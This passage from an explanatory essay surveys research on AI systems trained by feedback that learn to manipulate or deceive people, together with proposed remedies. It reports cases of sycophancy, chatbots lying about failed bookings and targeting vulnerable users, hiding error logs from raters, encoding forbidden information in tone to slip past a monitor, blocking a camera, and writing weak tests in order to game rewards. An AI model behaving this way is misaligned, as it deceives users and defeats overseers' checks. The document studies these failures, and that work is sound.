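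In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. In the other two settings, the filter often failed to detect the problem.

Standard tests also missed most of the change. The table gives scores on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

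| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, all gameable, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

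The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, presumably because nothing in the tests resembled the user profiles that triggered its behaviour. The chatbot trained with added safety data scored better than the original on all three tests but was still harmful in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training. A language model judging such conversations could recognise the obvious cases but often missed the subtle ones. Outsiders also rarely have access to these conversations.

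The simulation rewarded harmful behaviour more reliably than real life would. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The results show that a common type of training can find and exploit such rewards, but not how many real users would give them. The targeting result makes this less of a limitation, since a small minority of users may be enough for training to exploit.

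### When the rater sees only part of the world

The lies about bookings earned approval because users couldn't see that the tool had failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards when the human sees less than the AI does. This reverses the usual POMDP, because the AI sees the full state and the human has to guess it from partial observations, such as a log file.

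The human in the model forms a belief about what happened and calculates the expected return under that belief, called the apparent return. When comparing two runs with apparent returns x and y, the human prefers the first with probability σ(β(x − y)), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how consistently the human chooses the better-looking run. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent returns and trains the AI to maximise them instead of the true ones.

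A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, in which they compare the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the selected policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the human.
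- **Overjustification:** the selected policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return.

Under the same assumption about observations, they prove that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF selects a suboptimal policy and rates the truly best policy lower.

### A hidden error message

In one example, an AI sets up software on a user's computer. It first installs drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also hide any error message from the installation, in which case failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes concealment.

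The user sees only the log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the user can't tell whether the AI stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failure.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the user thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either. A silent log then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. Hiding errors leads to a visible success half the time and a silent log otherwise, so it appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

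Suppose instead that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The table compares the two cases, using the numbers that Lang and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| Policy after installing the drivers | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
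| Install, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, an example of deceptive inflation, the best policy is to install CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. The average overestimation is 1.5. In the second case, an example of overjustification, the best policy is to stop. But a log with no output now looks so suspicious that RLHF selects an installation that will probably fail, because it leaves a visible record.

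A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. If the user's suspicion is below 5/6, a silent log looks better than that, so RLHF rewards hiding errors over showing them. A trusting user therefore trains the AI to conceal its failures. A very suspicious user avoids this but may train it to do pointless work, as in the second case. The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the user knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

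### What feedback can reveal about the goal

A designer might try to correct RLHF by accounting for what the human couldn't see. Lang and colleagues ask what the designer could learn from the human's choices if the designer knew exactly what the human would believe after seeing each possible log.

Let Γ be the matrix that converts rewards for states into returns for runs, and B the matrix that converts those returns into the value the human expects from each log. The choices determine the true returns, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, if and only if

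ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The left-hand side is the set of changes to the returns that a change in rewards could produce without changing the expected value of any log. If this set contains anything other than zero, the human could have a different goal and still make exactly the same choices. When the human sees everything, the set contains only zero.

In the CUDA example, the human's choices don't determine their goal. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the setting that hides errors, so the choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the human thinks both are equally likely, adding 100 to one value and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change the feedback. Even with a perfect model of the human's beliefs, a learner could conclude that the human highly values installations with hidden errors.

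A second example has no such ambiguity. The AI installs the programming language Python and then may install NumPy, an add-on. If the log is silent, the AI either installed NumPy quietly or stopped after Python. We can work out the value of stopping from other runs, whose logs are unambiguous. Suppose that value is 1, the human thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and their choices show that a silent log is worth 3.5. The quiet installation must then be worth 6, since the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

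In tests with a simulated human, a learner that accounted for the human's beliefs found the truly best policy in three of four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left the goal ambiguous. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns if there is no ambiguity. Finding out what people believe is a larger problem, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated system.

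### When a helpful assistant hides something

An AI that hides an error message to win approval has the wrong objective. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant with the right objective would ever hide anything. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward depends on. The assistant interferes with an observation if another action would have given the human more information but otherwise had the same effects and the same immediate reward.

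An assistant that shares the human's reward often gains by keeping the human informed. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA with a 50% chance of success, and can first turn on logging. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives both of them a reward of 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would give −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and both get 0. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation succeeded, which gives an average of 0.5, so the assistant turns on logging.

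Emmons and colleagues also prove that three things can make interference worthwhile. One is that the assistant knows something it can't tell the human. Suppose a list shows six available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which two work with the rest of the software. A person choosing at random succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions from the list, the person always succeeds.

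The shorter list contains less information when that action is considered alone, but a human who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shorter list than from the complete one. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids interference if we judge the assistant's whole policy by what a human who knows it can learn. The assistant also doesn't need to edit the list if it can send messages freely.

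Interference can also help the assistant learn what the human wants. In another example, a person has to choose between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, which matters little to her. The assistant makes one of them appear to have a powerful graphics card. Her choice then reveals whether she wants a powerful graphics card, which the assistant needs to know for later decisions. The assistant has an incentive to interfere here only because she chooses whatever looks best at the time instead of using her choice to signal her preferences. The incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions.

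The remaining reason is human error. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. The human picks the better setting with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in expected value. With the summary, d is always 4, and the human earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, d is 1 or 7, and the average is 3.86, because the human makes more mistakes when the difference is small. Hiding the exact values helps slightly, even though neither side has private information.

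These are proofs about ideal assistants, and none involves training on people's reactions. But they imply that hiding information isn't by itself a sign of a bad objective. In the booking experiments, the evidence for a bad objective is that the chatbot concealed failures users needed to know about because doing so raised the ratings users gave it.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case involving real users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

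The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. It also found that the model's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. This kind of memory allowed the simulated therapy chatbot to identify its targets.

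Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users appeared to like it. A test based on approval is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way. Such a test can also make the problem worse, as A/B tests can with recommenders.

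This is evidence that real users' ratings can push a widely used model towards telling people what they want to hear. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no experiment that isolated the new signal. OpenAI also described how the model behaved, but not whether it changed users' beliefs.

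OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would penalise replies that users later regret. But, as with recommenders, a longer horizon can also reward a model for changing users in lasting ways, so OpenAI would need to check for such changes separately.

### Training for persuasion and engagement

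A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, not that it changed their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured changes of mind directly, in experiments with almost 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. One training method fitted a reward model to earlier conversations with people, then used it to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from among several candidates.

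Training for persuasion raised the models' effect on attitudes by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The reward model learned from people's actual reactions, but it only chose among replies the language model had already written. The experiment therefore shows that records of past reactions can help a model change people's beliefs, but it doesn't show what the model would learn from trial and error on people over a long conversation.

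In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and the audience chose between versions. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. On simulated social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Training involved no real customers or voters, so these figures depend on how well the simulated audience reflects human tastes.

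There is some evidence that the problem carries over to human judges. A user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that RLHF can teach language models to convince people that wrong answers are right. The stakes were lower than in the simulated therapy sessions, and the models were optimised for the judgement of evaluators. A model normally knows much less about evaluators than about its users.

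Some companies have gone further and trained chatbots on their users' engagement. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. They consider the chatbot's messages in one case consistent with the behaviour in their simulations. The training may not have been responsible, since chatbots can also produce harmful replies without it. To find out, a company would have to compare the model's replies to the same messages before and after it was trained on engagement.

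## Can a learner be kept from steering what it does not see?

Comparing a chatbot's replies before and after training can show that it has learned to steer people, but a designer would rather stop it from learning this. Filtering the training data, as Williams and colleagues did, removes only the behaviour that the filter recognises. Other remedies reduce what a learner gains from steering, so nobody has to recognise each harmful tactic.

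A learner gains from steering a hidden variable through two links:

action → hidden variable → later reward

A designer can keep the later reward out of training, calculate the reward as if the hidden variable had not changed, or penalize the learner for changing it.

### Shorter horizons

The simplest way to keep later reward out of training is to set the discount factor to 0. This lowers performance. For example, the sales program then never advises and gets a return of 1.9 from a wary customer instead of 4.95.

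Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that, during training, a learner cannot exert influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers. A short horizon also removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward at first. In one of their examples, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. The total reward is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so the recommender gains from converting Bob only if its horizon is at least three steps.

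They also prove a more general result for a simple case where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. Influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best available without it.

Other kinds of influence increase reward only over a short horizon. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A one-step recommender chooses it every time, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people just by shortening the horizon or just by lengthening it.

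It is also hard to be sure that a learner is myopic. The prisoner's dilemma experiments showed that an outer selection step can reward long-term effects even when each learner has γ = 0.

### Moving learners away from their effects

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy for that problem, called context swapping. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. Whatever a learner does to the hidden state then affects the learner that arrives next.

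In the two-state game, cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 1/2 now and raises the reward at the next step by 1. With swapping, another learner receives that later reward. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1, the learner that follows it earns 1/2, and the others earn −1/2, so the selection step removes the cooperator. This works only if the copies don't affect one another and there are more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

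Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both the prediction task and the two-state game. It also worked for the Q-learners that had kept cooperating at γ = 0. The main exception was a small population with frequent selection. Ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues found that swapping did not work well in the simulated news feed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the test in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and offered an explanation. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which speeds up drift in this simulation, so the interests ended up drifting further. Swapping also weakened the incentive without removing it, because each learner returned to the same copy at regular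 intervals.

Another problem is that a real platform cannot copy its users. A company could instead rotate recommenders among groups of similar users, but people in different groups may talk to each other.

A stricter version would show each person only one item during training. The learner would then never choose an item for someone it had already changed, so its data would contain neither later rewards from the same person nor the correlation between past and present actions that kept some Q-learners cooperating. But a recommender trained this way would learn nothing about how a person's interests develop over a series of items, and clickbait would still be rewarded, because the click comes immediately.

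### An overseer who looks ahead

A learner that considers only one step does badly at tasks in which useful actions pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by having an overseer look ahead instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the learner maximises

immediate reward + approval

and takes no account of later steps. The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the future. It has to come from a prediction, and not from observing what the action leads to.

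Suppose an overseer thinks plain advice to a wary customer is good for business, and gives advice an approval of 3 and a pitch no approval. The sales program learns to advise, because a pitch earns only 1. Now suppose flattery would win trust faster and lead to more sales, but the overseer sees no merit in it and gives it 0. An ordinary learner with a long horizon would learn to flatter. The MONA learner has no incentive to, even if the overseer doesn't know that flattery works or that it does harm.

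Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, like the one for recommenders, to prove that a MONA learner has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The learner can therefore still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

MONA was tested on three tasks in which an early step can make later cheating possible. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The ordinary learner and the MONA learner received the same reward at each step, but only the ordinary learner's tests also got credit for the reward its code earned. The ordinary learner learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. It got a higher reward than the MONA learner, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

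In the second task, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality.

The ordinary learner learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it summarised a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but raised doubts about the low disposable income of an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply. The MONA learner's score hardly changed and was about as high as possible without using nationality. The monitor mattered little, since the ordinary learner still hid nationality in its tone when the researchers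 accidentally rewarded mentions of it in one run instead of penalising them.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original researchers' released data for neural-network agents. The ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA learner never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

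### Where the approval comes from

The approval in Camera Dropbox was unusually good, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, fully myopic agents did the task less reliably. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, but planning too far ahead brought the cheating back.

Approval based on outcomes also brings back cheating. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the rewritten text to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The learner soon found a tone that led the fixed copy to take nationality into account, which raised the approval even though nothing in it referred to nationality.

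The sales program would have the same problem if its overseer set the approval from sales records. If the immediate reward and approval together equalled the average discounted earnings that followed each action, advice would score 4.95, a pitch would score 1.9, and flattery would score whatever it went on to earn. The program would still learn the same thing as an ordinary learner, even though it looked only one step ahead.

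A practical system would probably have to learn the approval from examples, and Heath made a first attempt at this. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated the probability that it was cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from these runs whether learned approval is safe.

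Even with good approval, a MONA learner gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred closer monitoring. They also say MONA can't prevent cheating in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

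### Leaving one route out of the objective

A designer can hide from the learner only the reward that comes through a particular variable, rather than all later reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say which of its values are good and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm, as with political beliefs. They train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects except those that pass through the delicate variable.

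Their small example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path for a reward of 1, or a short one for a reward of 10. A person is blocking the short path, but the agent can push them into the river. The agent's actions affect its reward by two routes:

action → person's position → reward

action → reward

The person's position is the delicate variable. The method removes the arrow from the action to the position and calculates the reward using the position the person would have had under some default action. The agent can still push the person, but the short path stays blocked in this calculation, so the agent gets no reward for pushing.

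The same calculation works for the sales program if we treat trust as delicate and hold it at "wary":

| Plan | Ordinary return | Return with the delicate variable held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |
| Pitch twice | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Advise, then pitch | 4.95 | 0.9 |

The agent now takes the long path, and the sales program pitches twice. The agent no longer has an incentive to change the delicate variable, but it may still respond to it, so it takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

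In the sales example, holding trust fixed also has a drawback, because it removes the incentive for honest advice along with the incentive for flattery. A designer who wanted the program to earn trust honestly would have to remove the incentive to influence something narrower than trust, such as false beliefs about the product.

The method also requires the designer to know more than the learner needs to, because the designer must name the variable, observe it at least partly and estimate how it would have developed by default. For this estimate, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how the variable normally changes, or using its present value. They point out that experiments alone can't determine effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

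### Changes that nobody intended

They tested all three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. The selection step scored each recommender as if users' interests had followed the baseline, so a recommender gained nothing from having changed them. Interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty to the platform changed as much as before. The researchers had left loyalty unprotected because they considered it legitimate to earn it through good service.

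Interests still drifted, though, because the simulation has drift built in. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people are already influenced from many directions. But they also point out that if the content that most interests someone also radicalises them, a recommender designed only to interest them will radicalise them anyway. They know of no way to prove that a variable is stable, although a single example can show that it isn't.

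### Charging for change

A penalty on change also covers accidental influence, because it depends on what happened to the user, not why. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) designed one for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Because preferences are not observed, they first estimate them with a neural network that takes what a user has seen and chosen and outputs a belief about the user's current preferences. They train the network so that its beliefs predict the user's next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.

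The network can then predict how a recommender that no one has yet used would change a user's preferences. The new recommender picks some items, the network simulates the user's choice, and the program adds both to the history and repeats.

To penalise the change in preferences, Carroll and colleagues add two terms to the recommender's objective. The first is how much the user would have enjoyed the chosen items with their initial preferences, and the second is how much they would have enjoyed the same items with the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender. Both terms fall if the recommender has taught the user to like things they would otherwise have disliked.

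They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table shows total engagement, then the same items' scores under each baseline.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
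| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drew users into one region of taste and showed them items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The myopic recommender moved them the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. It reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, to only about 8% below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. The high scores in the last two columns are less impressive than they look, because training rewarded the recommender for exactly those scores.

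These results come from training on the simulated users themselves, but in practice a company would train on the network's predictions. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised recommender, which changed people most, was more than twice the actual score.

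### Choosing the baseline

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline. Choosing one is as hard here as it is when judging whether a system has harmed someone. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline, and don't want a system that actively keeps people from changing.

Ideally, they would compare how users changed with how those users would have changed if they had known about all the available content and chosen freely. Nobody can collect such data, so they use a random recommender as an approximation. It does not optimize for anything, but it still influences people. In their simulation, users of the random recommender changed in the opposite direction from users of the other two. A person who had never used the platform might have changed differently from both groups.

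Penalties based on either baseline also discourage unfamiliar changes, even good ones. A tutoring program would lose reward for teaching well, and a recommender that helped someone discover a lasting love of chemistry would lose reward unless a random feed would have done the same.

### Earlier or later preferences?

The choice of baseline depends on whose judgement should count when a person changes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant can follow her earlier request or her later one, but not both.

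To study such cases, they extend the MDP so that the reward rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same meal can then have two different rewards. Adding the state of mind to the ordinary state would describe how Alice changes, but it wouldn't tell the designer which Alice should do the scoring. They compare eight ways of deciding:

| Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
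|---|---|
| The person's at that step | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Allows almost any influence that the person later approves of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Those they would have had without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course |
| The person's at that step, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
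| The person's at that step, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must prefer the result to having no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. RLHF for language models resembles the second row, because raters judge a reply after reading it.

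An assistant scored by a person's initial preferences can still change that person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. This changes his preferences, although the assistant gets no reward for changing them. He now dislikes being a poet, and by his new preferences every further step is worth −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts toward its score.

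The mathematics can't show which objective is right. If the conspiracy theories in Bob's case were replaced with difficult music that he dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would think the recommender had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

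### A ban based on effects

The law can prohibit some kinds of influence without choosing an objective for the learner. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

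The words "or the effect" matter because a model-free learner may distort someone's behaviour without having anything we could call an objective to do so. "Purposefully" is harder to apply to a technique that no person designed. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that the ban can still apply when a system has learned manipulative techniques by itself, for example from feedback that rewarded them.

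A company therefore can't defend itself by saying it never intended the manipulation. But a regulator would still have to show that people made decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, which again requires a baseline. The harm must also be significant, so a recommender that slightly shifted millions of people's opinions might fall outside the ban. A chatbot that encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin would be a much clearer case.
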